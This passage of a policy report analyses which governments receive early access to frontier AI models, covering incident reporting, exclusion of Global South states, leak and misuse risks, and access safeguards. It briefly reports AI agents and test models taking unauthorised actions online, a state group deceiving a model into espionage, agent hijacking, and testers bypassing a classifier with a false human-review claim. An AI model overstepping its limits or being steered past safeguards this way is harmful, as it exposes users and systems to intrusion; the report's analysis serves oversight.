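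Australia also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on the fifth day. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the bodies best placed to recognise what had happened, learned of it only after nine days. By then, officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

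Both sides could have avoided much of this by agreeing beforehand on a contact monitored around the clock, a deadline counted from when the developer first suspects a breach, and a rule on who announces it. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic contains none of these, so a similar one with OpenAI would not have helped. Few governments are better prepared. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

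The Australian government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A legal duty to report would give developers more reason to disclose breaches, but it would not have shortened the initial 54-day period unless it also required better monitoring.

### How a developer can share with several allies

A developer that wants to include these governments can make an agreement with each, work through the network, or let them rely on American and British results.

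Separate agreements suit governments that have something particular to test or protect. South Korea, for example, can check safeguards in Korean, and Japan can scan its banks' systems. An agency can get a model for its own defensive work only through such an agreement. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, argues that this access matters because a weaker model is not enough when attackers have a stronger one. A government can still do useful work while it waits for access, as South Korea has with Opus 4.7.

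Giving more allies access would take up more of the developer's staff time. If each test occupies two engineers for two weeks, tests by five allies would take 20 engineer-weeks per model. The developer may also need American consent for each country.

A shared test would spread that work. The developer could set up one connection, and Japan's 30-person institute could test the model in Japanese while other members tested it in their own languages. But the developer would have to trust ten members with different secrecy rules, including the EU's AI Office, which can fine the developer. If details leaked, it would be hard to find out who was responsible. A safer version would let two or three members test the model and send the rest a written summary. The network could rehearse this on a public model first.

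Relying on American or British results is the quickest option and exposes the model to the fewest people. It makes sense for a government without a working test team, as Australia was in May. However, the ally gets only what the testers may share, and it can't use a report to search its own software for flaws. When Britain's AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1, any government that depended on British results had none for that model. American and British testers also disagreed about whether o1 was better at hacking than older models, so an ally that saw only one set of results would have been too confident in them.

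For most launches, a developer could reasonably let allies rely on these results for general risks and reserve separate tests for governments that can add a language or expertise the first testers lack. It should ask CAISI and AISI before testing begins which findings they may pass on. Incident contacts should not depend on these testing arrangements, since a developer can exchange telephone numbers with every government whose systems its agents might reach, including those it would never trust with an unreleased model.

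## Governments without early access in the Global South

"Global South" is a loose label for Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and most of Asia. Membership doesn't depend on hemisphere, since the label includes India, which lies north of the equator, but not Australia. It also groups Kenya with the United Arab Emirates, which is far richer and has much more to offer an AI developer. People disagree about whether Singapore belongs.

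There is no public record of a government in these regions testing a frontier model before its launch. Only India is known to have obtained a Mythos model for one of its own agencies. CERT-In, which responds to cyberattacks on Indian networks, had access by 3 November 2026, 30 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 22 weeks after Japan and South Korea got access. Kenya and Singapore belong to the international testing network, but the network does not supply unreleased models.

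| Government | What it is known to have done | Result | What it can offer a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Asked the US government and developers for Mythos | Access for CERT-In by November 2026 | A huge market and an established cyber agency |
| Brazil | Approached Anthropic directly and through a consulate | No access as of September 2026 | A large market |
| Kenya | Signed a declaration with Anthropic | Cooperation on skills, research, safety and public services | Tests in Swahili and a seat in the network |
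| United Arab Emirates | Agreed to host data centres for OpenAI | No public record of early access | Money, electricity and computing sites |

### India

A few unnamed Indian organisations received Anthropic's Mythos Preview before their government did. They got it in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. On 3 July, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said India was asking the United States for access to Project Glasswing so that it could stress-test its systems, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

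Ten days later Krishnan described a formal process, still under negotiation with US authorities and the developers, and called US export restrictions a hurdle (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026). The US government had lifted its ban on Mythos 5 by then, but Anthropic was still coordinating with US officials about international partners, so India probably needed those officials' agreement anyway.

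While it waited, CERT-In held what Krishnan called a dry run. It set up a sandbox, or "war room", in which officials used other AI models to search software for vulnerabilities, fixed what they found, and worked out the procedures they would later use with Mythos.

Reports differ on how much these substitutes could do. In the 3 July account, existing models could handle 60–70% of the testing exercise. By 13 July, the same figure was being reported as the share of Mythos's capabilities that the substitutes offered. These claims are different because a model could do two thirds of the checks and still miss the flaws that made access to Mythos worth requesting. The British and American tests of the open-weight model Kimi K3 suggest the gap is widest on hard tasks.

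After CERT-In got access to Mythos, ministry sources said it would send material to the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. This caution makes sense if the developer hosts the model, because CERT-In would then have to send government software to computers it doesn't control. An agency in this position should decide which code it is willing to send while it is still negotiating access.

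Anthropic has not published the terms of the access, and it is unclear what secured it. India's talks took at least four months. Japan's banks had the model three weeks after they raised it with the US Treasury secretary, but they asked before the June ban.

### Brazil and its neighbours

In September, authorities in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Mexico still had no access to Mythos or OpenAI's Daybreak programme, according to Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). Folha wrote that only American and European authorities had access, but this omits authorities in Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia.

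Two Brazilian officials told Folha that they had tried to contact Anthropic's representatives and heard that joining depended on the company's senior leadership. Brazil's consulate in San Francisco, which specialises in technology diplomacy, also raised the matter without success. Neither company answered the newspaper's questions about working with Latin American governments.

Brazil does not belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and critical minerals. When the White House launched the initiative in 2025, it promised members priority access to American technology. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador had joined but still had no access to either company's restricted models, according to ministers and agency heads at a conference in Cancún. Joining would therefore probably not have been enough to get Brazil access.

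In June, during the American ban, Danielle Ayres, director of information security in the Brazilian president's security office, said Brazil was well protected but could not defend itself against something it did not know. She wanted Anthropic to share the model with the world (Lacombe, 2026, *Brasil não é Estado frágil diante de ameaças digitais*). Britain's AISI had published its tests of Mythos Preview in April, so Brazil could learn roughly what an attacker might do with such a model, but not which Brazilian systems would fail.

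President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took the complaint to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He called for rules on AI and accused "techno-oligarchs" of disregarding the international scientific panel on the technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, also speaking at the UN, repeated his call for the leading companies to cooperate and slow down. A slower pace would give excluded governments more time to prepare without giving them access.

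### Kenya and the United Arab Emirates

Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in September, days after the company named the country in a report on malicious uses of its models (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). The agreement covers AI skills, research, public-sector applications and safety (Bwire, 2026, *Kenya Signs AI Cooperation Deal with Anthropic*), none of which requires an unreleased model.

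The threat report may matter more to Kenya's security than the declaration. It described people using Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns, with case studies that also included Sudan, Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). A developer can detect such misuse by monitoring its own service and share what it finds without giving anyone access to a model. In early December, a Kenyan government technical committee proposed a national framework against AI-enabled attacks, including deepfakes, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*.

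The United Arab Emirates has much more bargaining power because it can supply the electricity, sites and investment that American developers need. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners, including the Emirati company G42, announced a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. But hosting a data centre does not entitle a government to use the models that run there, even if their weights are stored on site. An official who wants early access should ask for it while the developer is still negotiating for land and power, because the government will have less to offer afterwards.

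### What keeps governments out

Having a testing body helps a government get early access less than one might expect. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, but its cyber agency, not the institute, got Mythos in November. Kenya has a seat in the international network and is not known to have the model. For defensive access, a developer mainly needs a partner with systems to protect and a safe place to work, and a national cyber agency is more likely than a testing body to have both. A testing body matters more for access before launch, because a developer has little reason to share a model for testing with people who cannot test it well.

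Size does not explain Brazil's exclusion either. Brazil has over 200 million inhabitants, so an attack on some of its national systems could plausibly affect more than 100 million people, the scale Anthropic estimated for most of its June partners. Costa Rica has about five million inhabitants and would struggle to reach that scale however well it prepared.

A bigger obstacle is that nobody outside the companies and the US government knows how to apply. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those denied access. Brazilian officials heard that the decision lay with Anthropic's leadership. According to Folha, OpenAI's position is that the US government should lead this kind of technical cooperation. Brazilian officials could therefore spend months asking a company for something that Washington has to approve, or asking Washington for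 something that a company has to approve. India approached both, which is safer.

Developers also have a practical reason to keep the list short. If each test takes four engineer-weeks, testing with all 193 UN members would take 772 engineer-weeks per model, or nearly 15 years of one engineer's time. New models appear every few months, so companies could not offer every government its own test.

### What a country loses

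Engineers with access to Glasswing told Folha that its models find vulnerabilities up to ten times faster. Patrick Rinski, who leads Palo Alto Networks' security consultancy in Latin America, described two years' work being done better in four months, a sixfold speedup. His company is a Glasswing partner and sells security services, so these figures may be too high, but even a threefold speedup would matter to an understaffed agency.

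Early access for others can also create a short-term danger for those without it. When a software company fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the old version with the new one and work out what was wrong. Rodolfo Avelino, a computer scientist at the Brazilian university Insper, told Folha that this now takes days, and often only hours. Companies with access to frontier models are publishing record numbers of updates, which gives attackers more flaws to reconstruct and leaves organisations that are slow to update with more to install.

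Suppose a software company publishes an update on 1 March and attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes by 3 March. A ministry that installs updates on the last day of each month would be exposed for 28 days. Installing updates weekly would shorten this period, but access to Mythos would not.

Mythos would help more with software that only one country uses, such as a benefits portal, because foreign partners are unlikely to search it for flaws. Governments have the strongest claim to defensive access for these systems.

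Countries without access also lose the chance to test models in their own languages. In 2025 the international network tested two open-weight models with harmful requests in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. This is only modest evidence about the newest closed models. The testers also used translated requests, which can test whether a model refuses in Swahili but not whether it recognises a fraud or political rumour that exists only in Kenya.

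A developer could hire Swahili speakers to look for such failures, but a government can add information that contractors lack, such as the frauds people report to the police and the attacks its cyber agency has seen. Ayres made a related point when she complained that most AI tools "think in English" and argued that Brazil needed tools suited to Portuguese speakers.

Finally, these governments have no say in what counts as dangerous. The NSA's threshold is based on hacking ability, but Kenya might care as much about a model's skill at running influence campaigns in Swahili, since Anthropic's threat report covered such campaigns. A model could be very good at this and still fall below the NSA's threshold. US allies have no formal vote either, but Britain can raise its concerns through AISI's regular work with the developers.

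### Is limited access justified?

Developers have good reasons not to give an unreleased model to every government that asks. The model or the test findings could leak, and some governments might use the model against their critics or neighbours. Testers are scarce, and a tenth government running the same English-language hacking tasks would probably learn little.

Many countries also have more urgent problems than a lack of access to Mythos. In October, CERT-In warned about AI agents that had strayed out of companies' safety tests and agents run by criminals. *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that both kinds exploited old, well-known weaknesses. The Institute for Security Studies attributes much of Africa's vulnerability to low digital literacy and slow regulation, and a better model would fix neither.

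These arguments are stronger against giving every government its own test before launch than against sharing results or letting a capable agency defend its systems with a restricted model. Repeating a test can be useful, as it was with o1, and a test in a new language or on unfamiliar software isn't really a repeat. A developer can also reduce the risk of a leak by starting with a few users.

A government that needs basic security may still need early access, because it can fix its passwords and search its code at the same time. India did useful work without Mythos and still wanted it, but its slow start in November suggests that waiting a few more weeks would have done little harm. Brazil's case is stronger because its officials had no date for access and no list of conditions to meet.

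### Does exclusion push countries towards open-weight models?

RUSI argues that restrictions may lead countries to rely more on open-weight models, even though these are some months behind the frontier, and to invest in national models and skills. It expects China to benefit. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, Singapore's national AI programme builds on it, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

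This shows that Chinese models are popular, but it doesn't show that exclusion from early access is the reason. Companies, students and researchers around the world, including in the United States, download these models, and one organisation can download a model many times. Open-weight models are also cheap to adapt and can run on a government's own computers, which would attract users even if Anthropic offered Mythos to everyone.

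The timing also weakens the argument. Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile, announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February 2026, two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos. The Emirates had already been developing their Falcon models for years. UlizaLlama, one of RUSI's African examples, builds on Llama, from the American company Meta, so a regional model doesn't have to be Chinese or fully domestic.

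Within days of the June ban, people in India were debating a $5 billion annual fund for domestic AI and greater use of open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). The government began a strategy for AI infrastructure under Indian control to limit the effect of future restrictions, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. But it also kept negotiating for access to Mythos, which it accepted in November.

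Brazil's plans are much smaller. On 2 December its federal audit court lifted a block on a contract between Serpro, the state data-processing company, and MeetKai Brasil for a national "sovereign AI" platform (Queiroz, 2026, *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana*). The partners expect revenue of R$31.4 million over five years, which is far too little to pay for a frontier model. The court is still investigating a complaint about the deal.

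The Brazilian government still depends on Amazon, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Huawei for much of its computing, according to Capital Digital's *Soberania digital*. Its contracts do not always make clear who controls the technology or who can see strategic information. A domestic model running on these services would reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign models but not on foreign computing. Ayres did not expect Brazil to compete with the big foreign developers and said that doing so was not a priority.

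So far, exclusion seems to have strengthened the case for alternatives without making governments give up on American models. A ministry could use Qwen for translation, for example, and still ask for Mythos to search its code. Government purchasing records from before and after June 2026, particularly for cyber defence, would be better evidence of whether governments are turning away from the United States.

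### What would help

Four remedies could help governments that are unlikely to get their own tests soon.

| Remedy | What the government gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning without a model | News of breaches, misuse and urgent updates | A way to search its own systems |
| Shared results | Findings on a model's general risks | Tests of local software and missing languages |
| Seconded staff | Trained testers and some influence over what is tested | Control over the model and the results |
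| Regional testing body | Tests of its own at a shared cost | A quick start |

Warnings should come first, because they require few resources and do not expose any model. The organisations affected in the incidents behind CERT-In's October alert did not detect the AI agents themselves and learned of the intrusions only when the model's developer told them, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). An observatory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited by Folha, traced all 117 intrusions by autonomous AI in its records to American technology. This strengthens the case for incident contacts in every country.

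They could also tell national cyber agencies when a large batch of security updates is coming, without describing the flaws, so that the agencies could have staff ready to install them. CERT-In's *Advisories* already include a blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks and a list of 15 basic controls for smaller businesses. Other governments could adapt this kind of guidance without anyone's permission.

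AISI and CAISI could prepare a version of their findings for governments outside the network at little extra cost, subject to the developer's confidentiality terms. The most useful version would list the languages and kinds of system covered, so that readers in Nairobi or Brasília could see what had not been tested.

Secondment would help fill those gaps. A Kenyan tester working at AISI for six months could write tests in Swahili, try them on an unreleased model, and take home skills hard to learn from a manual. The developer would have no new site to secure, but it would have to approve the tester, and US officials might have to as well. The tester could stay in London for a higher salary, so Kenya should agree on a return date and a job to return to.

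A regional body would give governments the most independence. If the seven Latin American governments each ran their own test, they would take up 28 engineer-weeks of a developer's time, compared with four for a joint test. The governments would first need to agree on where to put the body, whose secrecy laws apply, and who may see the results. ENISA already existed when Anthropic offered it Mythos and still needed more than two months to meet the security requirements, so a new institution would probably take years. The regional body could begin by testing public models.

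Such a body would not have to design everything itself. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical testing. They proposed sharing tools, standard methods and case studies with more countries. China's World Internet Conference organised their report, and contributors came from Alibaba and Huawei, so the proposal also suits Chinese interests. The proposal is still reasonable, and AISI's Inspect software is already free to use.

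Without giving anyone a model, developers could also publish the security conditions for government access, name an office that receives requests, and promise to answer within 30 days and say whether Washington's consent is the obstacle. If refused, Brazilian officials would at least know whether to improve their security, talk to the White House or make other plans.

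## Guarding against leaks and misuse by governments that receive a model

If a developer shares an unreleased model with a foreign government, thieves could steal it from the government's systems, or the government could use it to attack others, pass it to another country or use it to help a domestic company. There is no public record of this happening with a model that a foreign government received early. The evidence for these fears comes mostly from other cases, including a hacking group that used an ordinary commercial product, a Korean company that lost its access, and the US government's own use of Mythos.

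### Theft from government systems

Foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" American AI companies' "models, research, and people", according to an NSA statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). Every government that tests a model gives those services another target.

In May, Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might be limiting access to Mythos partly to minimise leaks, and called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with Britain's AISI (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). He was guessing at Anthropic's reasons and gave no example of a leak from the office.

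The damage from a leak would depend on what the government held. Stolen weights would be the worst loss, because the thief could modify the model or study it to build a competitor, as Just Security points out. Most government testers have only a hosted connection, so a thief would find passwords, test results and perhaps details of unfixed software flaws.

A thief with a stolen password could distill the model by training another model on its answers. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that China-based AI companies were distilling American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). But distillation takes a huge number of answers, and a developer would probably notice that much traffic from a handful of testers. A leak of the test results may be the more realistic risk, because they can show where the safeguards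 are weak.

In July 2026, models that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. This was an accident, not a theft, but it shows that even an experienced government tester can lose control of a powerful model.

### Espionage and attack

The Commerce Department cited the risk of misuse by foreign military intelligence as one reason for its June order. The best evidence that a state would misuse a frontier model is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A small number of the intrusions succeeded, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

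The group tricked the model into treating the work as defensive security testing. A government tester would truthfully describe its work the same way, so a developer can't rely on the stated purpose alone.

However, the group used a commercial product and had no early access. A government that received a model 30 days before software companies did could spend that time searching for flaws with a tool the defenders did not have. The reports name no allied government that has done this, so for allies the concern remains hypothetical.

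### Passing the model to another state

The main case involves a company. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation directly linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Wired later identified the organisation as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Officials said they had threatened export controls over the access, while a source close to Anthropic said the company revoked it without being threatened with them.

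The public evidence against SK Telecom is thin. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. It still held a stake worth roughly $17 million in a joint venture with state-owned China Unicom. The larger concern was its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom denied having ties to China.

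Officials may have had other information. A person familiar with the matter said the June order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). It is unclear which group was suspected or how it might have gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order.

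The timing of the checks was also a problem. Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations with early access, and the administration reviewed it (Kim, 2026, *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*). Reviewing names before anyone receives the model would avoid having to take it away from a partner later.

### Help for a national competitor

A government could tell its country's AI companies what it learns from testing a model. A hosted connection reveals little about how the developer trained the model, but a competitor could still use the launch date, the test scores and the design of the safeguards.

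The European Commission has the clearest conflict of interest, because it supervises American developers and also wants to fund European alternatives. Canada's government likewise promotes Cohere, a Canadian developer. Neither is known to have passed on a developer's secrets. The Commission's rules include checks on outside experts' recent contracts with developers.

When AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, British officials worried that American companies were becoming protectionist, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

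### Foreign influence over American companies

In late 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations were trying to shape American AI policy without registering as foreign agents. His main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the UK's AI Safety Institute. He also objected to an agreement between the American and British governments to align their approaches to testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Digital Watch's *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy* reported that the centre denied wrongdoing.

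Cruz's examples were conferences, comments on draft guidance and meetings with officials. None involved a foreign tester forcing a company to change a model. AISI can recommend a change, but the developer decides whether to make it. The EU has more influence because it can fine a company or order a recall, but that power comes from published law and doesn't depend on early access.

### Misuse by the home government

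Most of the same concerns apply to the US government, and there is more evidence in its case. The NSA reportedly used Mythos first on its own systems and then to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The Financial Times then reported that the agency was using the model for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there.

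Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* reports that a newspaper's sources expected the model to help break into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations, and it is unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos in a live attack.

In April, CISA did not have access to Mythos, although some other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA is the country's main civilian cyber defence agency and helps to protect banks and power plants. The NSA also has a defensive role, but a programme meant to give defenders a head start should probably have included CISA.

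The government's 30-day window under Executive Order 14409 could widen the NSA's lead. The order calls for limits on use but does not specify whether an agency may exploit a flaw it finds in that time. Supporters of offensive use argue that America's adversaries will use such models too. That is a reason for the NSA to learn what the models can do, but an unfixed flaw leaves American companies and allies exposed to attack.

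The home government can also pressure a developer. In early 2026, during talks over a $200 million contract, the administration demanded that Anthropic allow use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. No foreign government is known to have treated an American AI developer this harshly. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), from five senators in August, asks what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to modify a model and raise the prospect of export controls if it refuses.

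Misuse at home would be hard to detect. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that "we wouldn't know" if governments were using harmful capabilities in models they saw early. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that the August framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. A proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. That would not necessarily help an ally whose systems the model had affected.

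### Are the fears applied unevenly?

SK Telecom lost its access over links to China, while Apple, which earns tens of billions of dollars a year there, was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. SK Hynix, part of the same group as SK Telecom, received Mythos in the same expansion, and there is no report that officials asked Anthropic to end its access. It is hard to see why SK Group's Chinese interests would matter for only one of its companies.

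Developers also treated the EU inconsistently. In May, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the AI Office, Schaefer reported. By July the Commission had access to that model, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). OpenAI's model may have been less sensitive, but the company evidently did not consider European institutions too leaky to receive it.

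There are good reasons to treat the home government differently. Congress and American courts can hold American officials to account, while an American developer has little recourse against a foreign intelligence service. Each additional recipient adds to the risk. However, Congress cannot ask about uses it does not know about, and the administration has kept the framework and the list of trusted partners secret.

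Officials could apply stricter conditions to foreign governments and still publish the criteria. The senators asked for the criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, and for steps to avoid disrupting allies' access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help set the rules so that they could apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Publishing the criteria would let an ally see which of its links were likely to cause trouble, without revealing what an intelligence agency knew about a particular company.

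### What the safeguards can do

A developer can reduce these risks with a combination of technical controls and contract terms.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer runs the model and testers send it requests | Theft of the weights from the government; use after access ends | Copying of answers; misuse while access lasts |
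| Named and vetted users | Each approved tester has a separate account | Use by unapproved staff and contractors | Misuse by an approved tester, or on a superior's orders |
| Logs | The developer records who used the model and when | Unnoticed use of a stolen account | What testers do with the answers |
| Time limits | Accounts close on an agreed date | A test that turns into permanent use | Misuse before that date |
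| Separation from intelligence services | Only the testing body holds accounts and raw results | Routine use of a test for spying | Secret orders from the government |
| Nondisclosure duties | The contract lists who may see the findings | Careless sharing with companies or other states | Deliberate leaks and legally required releases |
| Vulnerability rules | Testers report flaws and may not exploit them | Stockpiling of flaws found in tests | Flaws that testers conceal |

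With hosted access, the developer can also limit the damage from a stolen account by capping the number of requests slightly above what the test plan needs.

Logs are harder to agree on, because testers may not want the developer to read their questions. The European Commission can require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's evaluators. As a compromise, the developer could record only accounts, times and volumes, while the testing body keeps the full text and opens it to a joint inquiry after an incident. This would reveal a sudden surge in use but could miss a tester who used the model for something other than testing, a little at a time.

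Some of the closest allies cannot realistically separate their testing bodies completely from their intelligence services. AISI shares what it learns with British intelligence agencies, and the Canadian centre that received Mythos Preview is part of a signals intelligence agency. A workable rule would let testers share general findings about the model with the intelligence services, but not their accounts, the model's raw answers or details of unfixed flaws. A minister should sign this commitment, because a testing body could struggle to refuse its own government. The developer would still have to trust the government to keep much of the commitment.

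Nondisclosure duties are also hard to enforce against a state. A developer's main sanction is to withhold the next model. National law may require disclosure anyway, as when the Australian government gave parliament its emails about the Medicare breach, so the contract should require notice before any such release. To control sharing with other states, a developer could require its written consent for each new recipient. This would borrow from the American rules on classified information, which require explicit authorisation and an information-sharing agreement before a foreign government receives anything (Aftergood, 2017, *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments*).

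Rules for vulnerabilities need the most detail, because testing a model's hacking ability can uncover a real flaw in widely used software. The contract should name the person who will report the flaw to the software's maker, set a deadline such as two working days, and forbid anyone to use or share the flaw in the meantime. The US and British governments both have processes for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work, so the contract should state that they may not keep flaws found with the model.

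Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. This should reduce duplicated work, but it could gather details of many unfixed flaws in one place, and the order does not forbid agencies from exploiting them. An ally may prefer to report flaws directly to the software's maker.

### A request from a friendly government

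Suppose an American developer plans to release a model to the public on 1 March 2027. On 4 January, a friendly government with a testing team of 12 and an intelligence service that hacks foreign networks asks for early access. The team wants to test the model's hacking ability and its safeguards in the national language, and asks for a version with reduced safeguards. Germany could soon make a similar request. According to LawAI, a legal research group, its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute.

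The developer has three main options, assuming that Washington permits them.

| | Briefing | Safeguarded version | Reduced-safeguard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers learn | What the developer already knows and chooses to tell | Whether the safeguards hold, including in their language | What the model can do without its protections |
| What the intelligence service could gain | Early notice of new abilities | Little beyond what customers will have at launch | A tool for finding flaws before others can fix them |
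| Main conditions | No details of unfixed flaws or ways around safeguards | Separate accounts, a request cap and a closing date | A secure test environment and strict vulnerability rules |

The developer should start with a briefing, which the government can use to warn hospitals and banks about what is coming. If the government needs nothing more, the developer has no reason to risk sharing a model. In this case, the government also wants to test safeguards in its own language, which requires access to the model.

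Safeguarded access would meet that need with modest risk. The developer could give the briefing on 11 January and use the last two weeks of the month to check the team's test environment with a model already on sale. Six named testers could then use the new model from 1 to 19 February. This would leave ten days before launch to fix small problems, but a serious one might require a delay.

The developer should refuse to share the reduced-safeguard version this time. The team has no track record of containing such a model, and a version that helps testers measure hacking ability would also help the intelligence service hack. The government could instead write its own hacking tasks and let the developer or AISI run them on that version. It would get scores and a written explanation without controlling the model, though it would have to trust whoever ran the tests.

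For the next model, the developer could offer a small group of testers the reduced-safeguard version for a week if the February test went well, the government passed an outside inspection of its environment, and a minister agreed to the rules on intelligence staff and vulnerabilities. A larger team would speed up the work but would not by itself reduce the risk of misuse.

The choice would also change if the developer did not plan a general release. Even a safeguarded version could then give the intelligence service something most of its targets could not get, so the developer should apply some of the stricter conditions from the start. If the service asked to use the model in its own operations, the developer should treat that as a separate request.

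## Why developers favour some governments over others

Developers usually say they choose governments for their testers' expertise. Critics give more weight to the desire for contracts and lighter regulation, and to fear of the White House. Developers may also prefer testers who cannot fine them, and they have a practical reason to keep the number of tests small. A company can have all these motives at once, but each would lead it to serve somewhat different governments first, so the record of who got models, and when, helps to distinguish between them.

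### Expertise and secret knowledge

Microsoft announced its agreements with CAISI and AISI in May 2026. Its announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, attributes the agreements to national-security expertise "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with. Anthropic also says governments have deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

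The testers have earned some of this praise. In July 2025 CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but when it combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, about half its attempts succeeded. An attacker could have controlled the computer remotely and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Government testers also got past one of Anthropic's early classifiers by falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the material, and another of their attacks led the company to restructure its safeguards.

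This work took skill, but there is no sign that it required classified knowledge. Good private researchers could probably have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws. CAISI found them in the released product, although earlier access had helped it understand the design. The nuclear tests did depend on classified knowledge, so they better support Microsoft's use of the word "uniquely".

If developers choose governments for their expertise, they should give access first to those with strong testers and secret data. The United States and Britain fit this pattern. France is harder to explain, because it has nuclear weapons and capable intelligence services but is not publicly known to have tested an American model before release. It may have lacked a testing team that developers trusted. If so, a government needs both secret knowledge and people who can use it to design tests.

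### Goodwill and lighter regulation

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic first promised Britain access to their models at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, when the British taskforce was a month old. Britain did not yet have much expertise to offer, so goodwill is a more likely motive. The prime minister wanted to talk about the risks of the companies' products and had not yet decided what to do about them.

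OpenAI (2025) later proposed an explicit exchange in a submission to the White House. Companies would voluntarily give the federal government access to their models in return for relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures, including protection from state rules on frontier-model security. OpenAI acknowledged that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Bloomberg that part of the incentive ought to be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

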